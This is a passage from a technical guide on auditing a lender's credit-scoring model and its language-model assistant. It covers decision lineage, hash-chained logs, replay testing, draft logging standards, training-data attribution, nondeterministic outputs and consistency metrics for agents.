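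A probe detects only the concept it was trained to detect, so finding no sign that a model represents "this is a test" is no evidence about whether it represents postcodes. The model may also represent a concept that has no effect on its decision, and only an intervention can rule that out. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents its assistant from a supplier won't normally have. The developer may also withhold the full chain of thought to prevent competitors from training their own models on it.

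### What the assistant may put in a letter

The assistant drafts the refusal letter, but the tree model scores the application, so the assistant's explanation of the refusal is a guess based on the file, however sensible it sounds. The lender should compute the reason from the tree model, for instance by finding a change that reverses the decision, and use the assistant only to word it. An ordinary program can then compare the factor and figures in the finished letter with the computed ones. If the assistant has added another reason, such as a recent change of job, the lender should delete it even if the applicant did change jobs.

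Statements about the input are safer. The sentence "We used a monthly income of €2,800 from your March payslip" may go into the letter once someone has checked it against the payslip and the figure that the tree model received. This check doesn't rely on the assistant's reasoning, and the sentence gives the applicant specific details to correct if they are wrong.

The reasons for the assistant's own choices are harder to check. If it left out the overtime and the lower income led to the refusal, leaving out the overtime was one of the causes. The letter can state that the income figure excludes overtime, because the lender can verify this. The letter should not add "because it was irregular" until the lender has tested that reason. To do so, the lender can make the overtime regular in copies of the file and run the assistant several times on each version. If the assistant still leaves the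 overtime out, the stated reason is wrong. If it starts to count the overtime, regularity matters, though a note in the file might matter as well.

It would be simpler for the lender to adopt a written rule, such as counting overtime if it appears on each of the last three payslips, and have ordinary code apply it instead of leaving the choice to the assistant. Young describes a research method based on the same principle, in which a model translates a question into a program and the program produces the answer. This doesn't work for open-ended judgements, but whether to count overtime doesn't have to be one. The assistant would still have to read the payslips correctly, which the lender can check, and the letter could then give the rule as the actual reason.

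## Building a record that traces each decision

A year after citing an income figure in a refusal letter, the lender can defend that figure only if it has kept the payslip, the assistant's copy of the figure and the model that used it. It also needs a record of the links between them, because separate folders of old models and old applications don't show which model scored which application.

### The links in the chain

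The table follows one refused loan from the raw data to an officer's review. All the details are invented. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file.

| Link | What to record | Entry for application A-58213 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Source, date, right to use it, hash | Loan-book export of 5 January 2026, 412,000 past loans |
| Transformations | Script version, order of steps, rows removed | Script 61 removed 9,300 loans with no known outcome |
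| Training set | Version, number of rows, hash | TS-2026-01, 402,700 loans |
| Code | Versions of the training code and every library | Code version 7c1e, library list L-22 |
| Settings and seed | Every choice the engineer made, and the hardware | 800 trees, η = 0.05, seed 17, server type S4 |
| Model file | Version, hash | Model 14, hash beginning 9be2 |
| Approval | Who approved it, on what evidence, with what conditions | Validator 6, 3 February: churn 2.4%, limit 3% |
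| Deployment | Where and when the version was live, and the cut-off | All branches from 9 February; decline above 20% |
| Input | Feature values exactly as the model received them, and the documents behind them | 12 March, 10:42: income €28,000, debt ratio 48%, 18 other features |
| Output | Score, decision, reason given | Score −1.19, risk 23.3%, declined; letter names an income of €30,500 |
| Human action | Who reviewed the decision, what they saw and what they did | Officer 31 checked the payslip and upheld the refusal on 20 March |

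The first eight links are the same for every application that this deployment scores. The lender can record them once and add the deployment's identifier to each decision, so only the last three links need to be stored each time.

To replay the score, the lender needs only the model file, the input and the software that runs the model. It needs the training records to find out why the model learned a pattern, or to rebuild the model without some faulty data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a list of what went into the model is not enough for this. Because training is not deterministic, the record must also cover how the training ran, including how the hardware was arranged.

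The same paper treats policy decisions as separate links, because changing a threshold can put a different model into service even if the data and settings stay the same. If the lender's churn limit had been 2%, model 14 would have failed because its churn was 2.4%, and model 13 would have scored this application.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "provenance" for a record that covers lineage, ownership, custody and licences, and therefore the right to use the data. If the lender had bought some of the 412,000 loans from another firm, lineage would show that they entered the training set, but only the full provenance record would show whether the lender was allowed to use them.

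### Identifiers, hashes and logs

Each link needs an identifier that always refers to the same thing, such as "Model 14". "Current model" would refer to a different model after the next update. Even with a fixed identifier, someone could replace the file it refers to without changing the identifier.

A cryptographic hash guards against this. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string, called its hash. If anyone alters one income in the training set, the hash changes, and no publicly known method can produce a second file with the same hash. A matching hash therefore shows that the file is unchanged, but not that its contents were correct. The lender also has to keep the file itself, because nobody can rebuild it from the hash.

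The log of events needs protection too. In an append-only log, people can add entries but not change or delete them. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a simple way to detect tampering, which they built into an open-source prototype. Each entry eₙ gets a hash that also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

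If someone edits the approval of 3 February, its hash no longer matches, and a program that recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch. But a person with full control of the log could edit the entry and recompute every later hash. A chain that has lost its last 50 entries also passes the check, because the remaining entries all match, although Ojewale and colleagues write that checking the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log. The lender can close both gaps by sending the latest hash to an outside party every night, but no hash can reveal an event that the software never logged. Ojewale and colleagues list a similar measure, external timestamping, as an option.

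Two kinds of document summarise the model-level links. A model card briefly describes a model's intended use, test results and limits. A bill of materials lists the model's components, such as datasets, libraries and base models, with their versions. If a library turns out to have a fault, the lender can use the bills of materials to find every model that used it. Neither document covers individual decisions, and model cards, which people often compile by hand, describe a model at only one point in time.

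### What the assistant adds

In the table, "income €28,000" looks like a simple input, but the assistant produced it in several steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the term decision–action lineage for a chain that runs from the source through retrieval, the model's processing and memory to a decision and the action that follows. Ordinary data lineage is only the first stage. For each run of the assistant, the lender should record:

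- the full prompt, including the standing instructions and the version of any template;
- each retrieved document, in the form in which the model received it;
- each tool call, with its time, arguments and result;
- the provider's exact model version, not just the name of the model family;
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the program picks less likely words;
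- the complete output.

Suppose the applicant's payslip shows €2,833 a month but the application has €2,333, which lowers the annual income from about €34,000 to about €28,000. The text-reading tool misread a digit if it returned 2,333, but if it returned 2,833, the assistant copied the number wrongly. These faults need different repairs, and nobody can tell which one occurred from a log that holds only the final figure.

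Prompt templates and settings can also change while the model stays the same. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant recommends a product that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank must know which model version, prompt template and settings were active at the time, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix.

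Their prototype stores hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview, to limit the sensitive data in the log. The lender can use a hash to confirm that a saved prompt is genuine, but not to recover a prompt that nobody saved, so it needs a separate store for the full texts, with stricter access controls.

### What a hosted model hides

When a provider runs the language model on its own servers, the lender can record what it sent and what came back. It can't record or hash the model's parameters, and it can't see the training data, any instructions the provider adds to the prompt, or changes to the software and hardware. The provider supplies the version name in the response, and the lender can't verify it independently. Once the provider retires that version, nobody outside the provider can rerun it.

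The lender can still replay the refusal without the assistant, because the tree model needs only the figures the assistant produced. This is a good reason to store those figures as a separate record.

For the assistant, the lender has partial substitutes. It could run the assistant on the same 50 test files every night, and a sudden rise in copying errors would suggest that something had changed even though the version name had not. It could also negotiate a contract that requires the provider to give notice of changes and keep old versions available for a fixed period.

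The provider can also supply signed statements. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* proposes lineage attestations, which are signed claims about a model's dependencies that a program can check without seeing proprietary details. Existing frameworks for such claims, in-toto and SLSA, assume that each product has one parent and a deterministic build, so they don't fit a model merged from several others. Ojewale and colleagues similarly suggest that the provider publish a signed pointer to an entry in its own log, along with hashes and version identifiers. A valid signature establishes who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement could still be false.

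### Which training examples influenced a decision

Lineage shows that a particular past loan was in training set TS-2026-01, along with 402,699 others. All of these loans are in the lineage of every decision that model 14 makes, so lineage can't show which ones led to this refusal. Engineers can try to identify them with training-data attribution, which estimates how the output f(x) for applicant x would have differed if they had trained the model without example z.

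The direct method is to remove the example and retrain, but doing this for every loan would take 402,700 training runs. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining:

f₋z(x) − f(x) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f₋z is the model trained without z, n is the number of training examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z changes with each parameter. Removing z takes this gradient out of training. Multiplying by the inverse of H converts that change into a shift in the parameters, and ∇f(x) converts the shift into a change in the applicant's score.

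The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss and that removing one example shifts the parameters only slightly. Training of large neural networks often ends somewhere other than a minimum, and their H is so large that it must be approximated. Split points in trees have no useful gradient, so versions for trees hold the splits fixed and estimate only how the leaf values would change. They therefore miss any change in the splits themselves.

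Other methods add up how much each training step on z also changed the loss on x. Still others train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a formula that predicts the output from which examples were included. For language models, searching the training text for passages that resemble the output takes less computation, but those passages may not have influenced it.

The lender would learn more from testing groups of loans than single ones, because one loan would probably change the predicted risk by much less than a new seed does. Suppose it suspects 2,000 loans that came through one broker. It trains 20 models with these loans and 20 without, each from a different seed. The applicant's average predicted risk is 22.9% with the loans and 21.4% without them, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is 0.5 · √(2/20), or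 about 0.16 points, so the 1.5-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The broker's loans raised the predicted risk, but the average without them is still high enough for the lender to refuse the applicant.

Such a result is an estimate about a training procedure, whereas lineage records what happened, and the lender can check that record against a hash. Estimates can also mislead when the training set contains duplicates. If the same loan appears twice, removing either copy may change almost nothing, so both get an influence near zero even if together they matter.

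*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) reports that tools such as MLflow and ModelDB record settings and versions, but that existing systems leave out the history of individual examples during training. For the lender, that history would show which of the 800 trees were trained on a sample containing a given loan, but not how much the loan mattered. For language models, the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes logging the datasets and intermediate results during training, which only the developer can do.

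### Measuring completeness, retrieval time and replay

The simplest measure is the share of decisions with every link present. A link should count as present only if its identifier leads to a real record and, for a file, the hash matches. If each of the eleven links is present for 99% of decisions and the gaps are independent, only 0.99¹¹, or about 90%, of the traces are complete. A gap in a shared link affects many decisions at once. If nobody recorded the seed for model 14, for example, every decision that model made has an incomplete trace. The lender should therefore report completeness for each link as well as overall.

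Retrieval time should be measured from when someone asks about a decision, giving only the applicant's name and a rough date, to when the whole trace is available. Suppose that in a drill with 20 requests, 18 take under 15 minutes and two take nine days because the lender has to ask its provider for records. The median and the slowest times are more informative than the average, which is about a day even though no request took close to a day.

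Suppose the lender draws 200 decisions at random from the 20,000 it made in February and March, and 188 replay exactly. The replay rate p is 94%. With n = 200 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

This runs from about 90% to 97%, so roughly 700 to 2,000 of the 20,000 decisions would not replay. The lender required every decision in the regulator's sample to replay, and that requirement is clearly not met. Even if all 200 had replayed, the failure rate could still be about 1.5%.

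To diagnose the other 12, the lender changes one link at a time and replays them again. It tries the previous model, then an earlier copy of the input, then the original type of server. It also looks for anything the failures have in common, such as a date or a branch.

| Cause | Evidence | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One of four servers kept running model 13 | All five come from that server between 9 and 12 February, and model 13 reproduces the scores | 5 |
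| A later correction overwrote the input | The income field changed after the decision, and the value in a backup reproduces the score | 4 |
| The replay used a different processor | Scores differ only from the seventh decimal place, and the original server type reproduces them | 2 |
| Unknown | No single change reproduces the score | 1 |

The server fault is the most serious because the log recorded the wrong model. About 500 applicants went through that server in those four days, so the lender has to review all of them, not just the five in the sample. To avoid losing overwritten inputs, the lender needs a store that keeps the old value when someone corrects it. The rounding differences changed no decision, and the lender could allow for them by setting a tolerance before the next test. All 12 cases, including the unexplained one, should stay in the report as failures, because the stored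 records did not reproduce the scores, even where the lender later found the cause.

Successful replays can also hide errors. If someone changed a stored income from €28,000 to €28,400 after scoring and the change crosses no split point, the score stays the same. Some of the 188 successful replays could therefore have used altered inputs. The lender can detect such changes by storing a hash of the input at the moment of scoring and comparing it with a hash of the input used in the replay. Neither check will detect a payslip that the assistant misread, because the model originally received the wrong figure.

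### The two logging standards

Two standards on AI logging are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as the technical foundation and the European prEN 18229-1 as the intended link between such work and the EU AI Act, whose Article 12 requires automatic logs.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1:2026) requires the provider to choose a level of traceability based on the system's intended purpose and the hazardous situations the provider has identified. Harm here includes interference with fundamental rights. The first criterion in the table of levels is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed.

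The lender could need to keep its records for years. An applicant who loses a house because of a wrong refusal doesn't get it back when the lender corrects the decision. Discrimination may be detectable only when someone compares thousands of refusals. Keeping records for longer also increases the risk to applicants' privacy, which the lender has to weigh separately.

The draft's definition of traceability requires less than a full trace. For Article 12, the logs must allow a provider or authority to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log showing that model 14 scored loan applications throughout March might meet this definition without containing the features needed to replay A-58213. However, the draft also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, such as the server staying on model 13. A log that recorded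 only completed updates would have no entry for it.

Under the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence*, the choice of which events to log depends largely on a risk assessment. An entry can include a time, a source, an event code, a severity level and content such as input features and output values, but these fields are optional. Logs must make it possible to connect related entries, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. However, the provider must explain and justify its logging criteria.

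VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists what logs must capture under that draft. Most of the items concern errors, such as their codes, severity and recovery steps, along with times and component identifiers. A routine refusal involves no error, so the lender should define every credit decision as an event to log and give the applicant's right to contest it as the justification.

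Neither standard was final when Smith wrote on 5 June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft, and the German standards institute DIN lists it at that stage in *Artificial intelligence*, as FprEN ISO/IEC 24970:2026. The European draft went out for enquiry, when national bodies comment on it, on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. That would be six months before the AI Act's logging duty starts to apply to credit assessment.

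The enquiry text may change less than usual. Under a decision described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI drafts can skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive, and the committee then addresses comments in the next version. If prEN 18229-1 takes this route, a gap reported now could remain in the first edition. The lender can use both drafts as checklists, but it shouldn't promise conformity to either yet. Following the European standard will create a legal presumption of conformity only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

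### Records in practice

Practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) valued lineage but found it laborious to use. One said that "any data without lineage is not trustable", and another described the need to trace from "decision to model to data". A third spoke of a "pixel to torque" problem in vehicles, where it is hard to tell whether the camera image, the training data or something inside the model made a car act wrongly. The study concludes that such failures can be traced, but only indirectly and with a lot of work. These interviews identify kinds of difficulty but can't establish how common each one is.

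Tracing a decision takes effort partly because the records are scattered. Ojewale and colleagues observe that in many current deployments of language models, the relevant facts are spread over experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Experiment trackers record technical details as they arise, but they often omit who approved a change and why.

Software can capture most of the technical links automatically. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* bases its lineage design on OpenLineage, a format that lets data pipelines report each run with the datasets it read and wrote. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites MLflow2PROV, which extracts provenance from experiments already logged in MLflow. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues attaches to a common training program with a couple of lines of code, then logs the settings, seed,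 test results and saved models.

Approvals are harder to record automatically, because a person has to write down the reason for a 20% cut-off. The prototype has a separate command that asks the approver for a name, a rationale, the models concerned and any conditions, and writes the answers to the same log as the technical events. The prototype shows that such a log is feasible. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate its use with invented incidents, so it is not evidence that investigations in real organisations become faster or more accurate.

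They also suggest requiring that the logs of high-risk systems contain an approval before any entry for a completed deployment. The lender could build this rule into its release software, so that a model without a recorded approval can't go live. The validator might still approve a model without reading the test results, and the log wouldn't show that.

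## Measuring stability on repeated and slightly changed inputs

Two of the lender's replayed scores differed only from the seventh decimal place onward, and no decision changed. In a language model, a difference that small can change a word, which can then change the rest of the output because each word depends on the words before it.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Some variation is deliberate, because the software usually picks each token (a word or word fragment) at random from the likely ones. Even at a temperature of zero, when it takes the most likely token instead, the same input often gives different text. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

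The problem arises because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which a program adds them can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to so large a number, but evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A language model adds long lists of products at every step, and a graphics processor (GPU) spreads this work over many cores.

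The same input can produce different outputs because the order in which a server adds numbers depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests it processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum between several cores and then adds the partial results. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the lender could send the same payslip at noon and at midnight and get two different figures. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another common explanation, that the order of the additions varies because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this passage and disagrees, pointing out that a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

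Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct completions. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The lab then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, in the attention step, where the model relates each token to earlier ones, the new kernel always splits a sum of 1,000 items into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing piece sizes to suit the load. With the new kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on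 one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel, which is about 60% longer than the standard software. The lab had not tried hard to optimise the deterministic version.

Using more digits in calculations also makes outputs more stable. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In the 32-bit format FP32, both standard deviations were zero. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one moves accuracy by more than 3 points. On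 a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 point in BF16 and 0.1 in FP32, so FP32 reduced the variation but did not always remove it. FP32 also takes twice as much memory as BF16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32.

Rounding changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied in probability. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Reasoning models produce many such near-ties in long chains of thought, so their outputs can diverge at more points.

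Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities directly, over 50 runs in which other prompts shared the batch. Most barely moved. The variation was large only for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and it grew with batch size, while the model and the make of GPU mattered little. The mathematics explains the pattern. If only two tokens compete, with probabilities p and 1 − p, a small change ε in the gap between their raw scores shifts p by about

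p(1 − p) · ε

This is 0.25ε at a probability of 50% but only 0.01ε at 99%. Fu and colleagues suggest that a tester could therefore estimate a model's exposure from the token probabilities of a single run. A model will probably read a clearly printed digit on a payslip the same way each time, but wording a refusal letter involves many near-ties between possible tokens.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists sources of variation in an agent that lie outside the model, including retrieved documents, memory, parsing rules, timeouts and live data. Fixing the random seed doesn't stop a database row from changing between two runs, so the lender should run its tests both with stored documents and tool results, to isolate variation from the model and its server, and with live tools, to measure the variation applicants experience.

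### Agreement and all-of-k success

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the chance that two runs on the same input give the same answer. If K runs produce answer a on nₐ occasions, it is

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [K(K − 1)]

summed over the different answers. Suppose the assistant reads one payslip ten times and records €2,800 nine times and €2,300 once. The agreement rate is (9 × 8) / (10 × 9), or 80%. Some reports instead give the share of runs with the most common answer, which is 90% here, so a requirement has to say which it means.

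The lender also has to define what counts as the same answer. The most common Feynman completion, counted by exact wording, accounted for under 8% of the runs. But the completions first differed where some had "Queens" and others had "New York City", and these don't conflict because Queens is part of the city. The lender should compare the recorded income and the main reason for a refusal, and ignore harmless differences in phrasing.

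Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how consistently they answer the same question. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models multiple-choice questions ten times each and counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine answers matched. For Llama-3-8B-instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, the share of consistently answered questions fell from 79% at a temperature of 0.3 to 50% at 1.0, while average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%. Three larger models answered between 87% and 99% of questions consistently, but one of them, Mixtral 8x7B, was consistently wrong on 29% of all questions.

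When an agent's work is scored as either right or wrong, all-of-k success is the share of tasks it solves in all k runs. If pₜ is the chance of solving task t in one run and the runs are independent, the expected all-of-k success is the average of pₜᵏ over all tasks. Two agents with the same average accuracy can therefore differ in all-of-k success.

| | Solves every task 90% of the time | Always solves the same 90% of tasks |
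|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Solved in all of eight runs | 43% | 90% |
| Solved at least once in eight runs | Almost 100% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9⁸. The agent in the last column is easier to manage. If the tasks it fails are all handwritten payslips, the lender can send those to a clerk. The other agent might fail on any file, and a successful trial run on a file is little evidence that the next run will succeed.

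To estimate all-of-k success, the tester runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes c. The estimate for that task is the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, the estimate is 9/45, or 20%. The average over many tasks is unbiased and much more informative than the estimate for one task.

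### Consistency in AI agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate three kinds of consistency, all scored from 0 to 1.

| Kind | Formula | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p̂ₜ − 1)², where p̂ₜ is the share of runs that solved task t | Success or failure |
| Trajectory, by distribution | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs | How often each type of action occurs |
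| Trajectory, by sequence | 1 − average edit distance between pairs of runs, divided by the length of the longer run | The order of the actions |
| Resource | exp(−average of σ/μ), where σ is the standard deviation and μ the mean of a cost | Money, time, number of calls |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when two runs use each type of action equally often and 1 when they have no type in common. The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the assistant opens the payslip, opens the bank statement and writes the figures, and in a second run opens the two documents in the opposite order. Its distribution score is 1 because the divergence is 0. Its sequence score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, because two of the three steps need replacing. If its resource use typically varies by 20% of the mean, its resource score is e^(−0.2),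 or 0.82. Overall consistency is the average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores, where the trajectory score is the average of the distribution and sequence scores.

Over many runs, the first agent in the 90% example would have an outcome consistency of 0.64 and the second would have 1. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score should be reported with accuracy. Using few runs also inflates the score. With five runs per task, as in this study, an agent that succeeds or fails by coin flip scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

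Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 general-assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other airline tasks because of errors in the benchmark. They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard for the same research, reports a substantial gap between solving a task at least once in k runs and solving it in all of them. Agents took similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, and their costs fluctuated most on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to tackle a task. Over the 24 months, a combined score for consistency,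 robustness and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although task accuracy rose on both. These results come from two benchmarks with one agent program each, so they don't predict how consistently the lender's assistant will read payslips.

### Measures for changed inputs

Applicants' files are rarely identical. An officer may phrase a request differently, a bank may reformat its statements, a scan may blur a digit, or a field may be empty. Three measures describe how these differences affect the output, and they support different conclusions.

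The average-case flip rate is the share of changed inputs that produce a different output from the original input. Testers draw the changes at random from a stated distribution, and the rate estimates how often real changes will alter the output if they follow the same distribution. As in the hint test, testers have to allow for outputs that differ by chance. If the assistant records a different income in 2% of plain reruns and 5% of reruns with reworded instructions, the rewording accounts for about 3 percentage points.

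Worst-case sensitivity is the share of cases in which at least one allowed change flips the output. Suppose the lender makes 20 small changes to each of 1,000 applications, and 200 of the 20,000 reruns flip the decision. The flip rate is 1%. If ten applications flipped every time, the measured worst-case sensitivity is also 1%, but if 200 applications flipped once each, it is 20%. The measured share is a lower bound unless the lender tests every allowed change, because an untested change could still flip a decision.

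A certified radius is a distance within which a proof guarantees that the output stays the same. The lender can calculate it exactly for one feature of its model, because the score changes only at split points. Suppose an applicant has an income of €30,150, and the model, with the debt ratio recalculated for each income, would approve the applicant at any income above €30,000 but refuse at €30,000. An error of less than €150 in the recorded income would not change the decision.

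When several features change at once, the number of combinations grows quickly, but the lender can calculate an upper bound on the risk instead of testing each one. For each of the 800 trees, a program finds the highest output for any application within the allowed range, then puts these outputs into the score formula. If the resulting risk is below the cut-off, no allowed change can turn the approval into a refusal. If it is above the cut-off, the test is inconclusive, because two trees may reach their highest outputs at different incomes, which no single application could have.

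Large neural networks often need another method, randomised smoothing. The tester adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and takes the majority answer. For a yes-or-no decision with normally distributed noise, if a share p of all noisy copies would give that answer, it cannot change within a distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 90%, the radius is 1.28σ. Since the tester estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, and it covers the majority vote, not the original model's single answer.

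Every certificate needs a precisely defined set of changes, such as "any income within €500". "Any reasonable paraphrase" is not precise enough, so the lender has to sample and search paraphrases of the assistant's instructions instead. A certificate also doesn't show whether the original answer was right.

For changed inputs, Rabanser and colleagues instead divide the accuracy after the change by the accuracy before it and cap the result at 1. This ratio can hide flips. If rewording 100 tasks makes an agent fail eight it used to solve and solve eight it used to fail, the ratio is 1 although 16 results changed. Even by this measure, several models did markedly worse on GAIA when the instructions were paraphrased. Most models coped well with timeouts, error messages and reformatted data, though the tests covered only some of the disruptions that agents meet in use.

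### Choosing changes that should not matter

When a small change to the input changes the model's decision, that is a fault only if the correct decision stayed the same. The tester therefore needs to write down, before the test, why each change should make no difference. For example, if a lender's written policy rejects debt ratios above 45%, rounding a ratio from 45.4% to 45% changes the correct decision, so the model's decision should change too.

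Paraphrases need particular care because rewording can make a task easier. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five versions of each task. One of their sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. The only automatic filter they describe removed formatting debris and very short texts. The lender could give the original to one officer and the paraphrase to another, and drop any pair for which the officers disagree about what the assistant should do or how hard the task is.

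Format changes are easier to justify because they don't change any facts. In the τ-bench tests, for example, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber". The order of options shouldn't affect the answer either, but it often does. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the option in one particular position up to 92% of the time. If the assistant has to choose between two possible income figures, the lender should run each case with the figures in both orders.

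Noise added to test inputs should resemble real errors. A payslip reader that confuses 8 and 3 can turn €2,800 into €2,300, an error that random noise of a few euros would not produce. The lender can collect the assistant's past copying mistakes and apply them to clean files. Many of these errors will be large enough to change the correct decision. The lender should use those to test whether anyone catches them, and use the smaller errors to test stability.

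A missing value removes information, so an unchanged decision isn't always the right result. If the income field is empty, the best response may be to ask for a payslip or refer the file to an officer. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count this as reliable behaviour because the system detects the gap and hands the case over. The lender should report separately how many decisions stayed the same, how many went to an officer and how many changed without warning.

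The test set also needs changes that should alter the answer, such as a payslip showing €3,800, to detect an assistant that records €2,800 for everyone.

With a fixed budget, varying the input is usually more informative than repeating it. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which increasing the repeats from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. In their own study of cultural values in 20 models, the ranking of the models held when the role, topic, language or temperature changed, but the scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A lender choosing between two assistants may therefore need only the ranking, but to check that 98% of letters are correct, it needs a score measured under its own conditions.

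### Whether variation is a fault

Thinking Machines Lab regards unexplained variation as a bug that engineers should find and fix. An engineer can't tell whether a repair worked if the output would have changed anyway. Variation can also be unfair to customers. Pinhanez and colleagues note that in many countries, giving customers different answers to the same question counts as deception or discrimination.

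Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) take the opposite side in *Stochastic CHAOS*, arguing that a language model represents a range of possible answers and that forcing one answer per prompt hides the rest. In a test at temperature zero, a model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly may appear always right, and one with a 40% chance always wrong. The test may miss rare but dangerous outputs. The paper also reports that methods which sample several lines of reasoning and combine the answers do worse when every line has to be the same.

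These are good arguments against judging a model by one output, but not against batch-invariant kernels. Engineers can remove the variation from server load and still sample tokens at random, recording the seed for each draw. Testers can then see the full range of answers and reproduce any of them. Joshi and colleagues themselves separate intentional sampling from numerical noise and distinguish three goals: identical output, a stable distribution of outputs, and stable meaning. A refusal letter needs only stable meaning, while the income figure has to be identical. Rabanser and colleagues point out that repeating the same ideas every time would be a defect in brainstorming.

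Variation between repeated readings can help to catch errors. Suppose the assistant misreads 2% of payslips at random. If it reads each of 10,000 payslips twice, the two figures will differ in about 390 cases, which the lender can send to a clerk. Both readings will be wrong for only about four payslips, whereas a single reading would produce about 200 wrong figures. A fully deterministic assistant would give the same figure each time it read the same scan, so a second reading would catch nothing. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so it doesn't cover cases such as a smudged digit that the assistant misreads the same way every time.

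## Measuring stability across retraining, updates and time

The same applicant file can get a different decision next month because the lender regularly retrains its tree model and the provider may change the language model behind the assistant.

### Churn and negative flips

Suppose two versions of a yes-or-no model are each 90% accurate on the same 10,000 cases. Each makes 1,000 errors, and 700 of the errors are the same.

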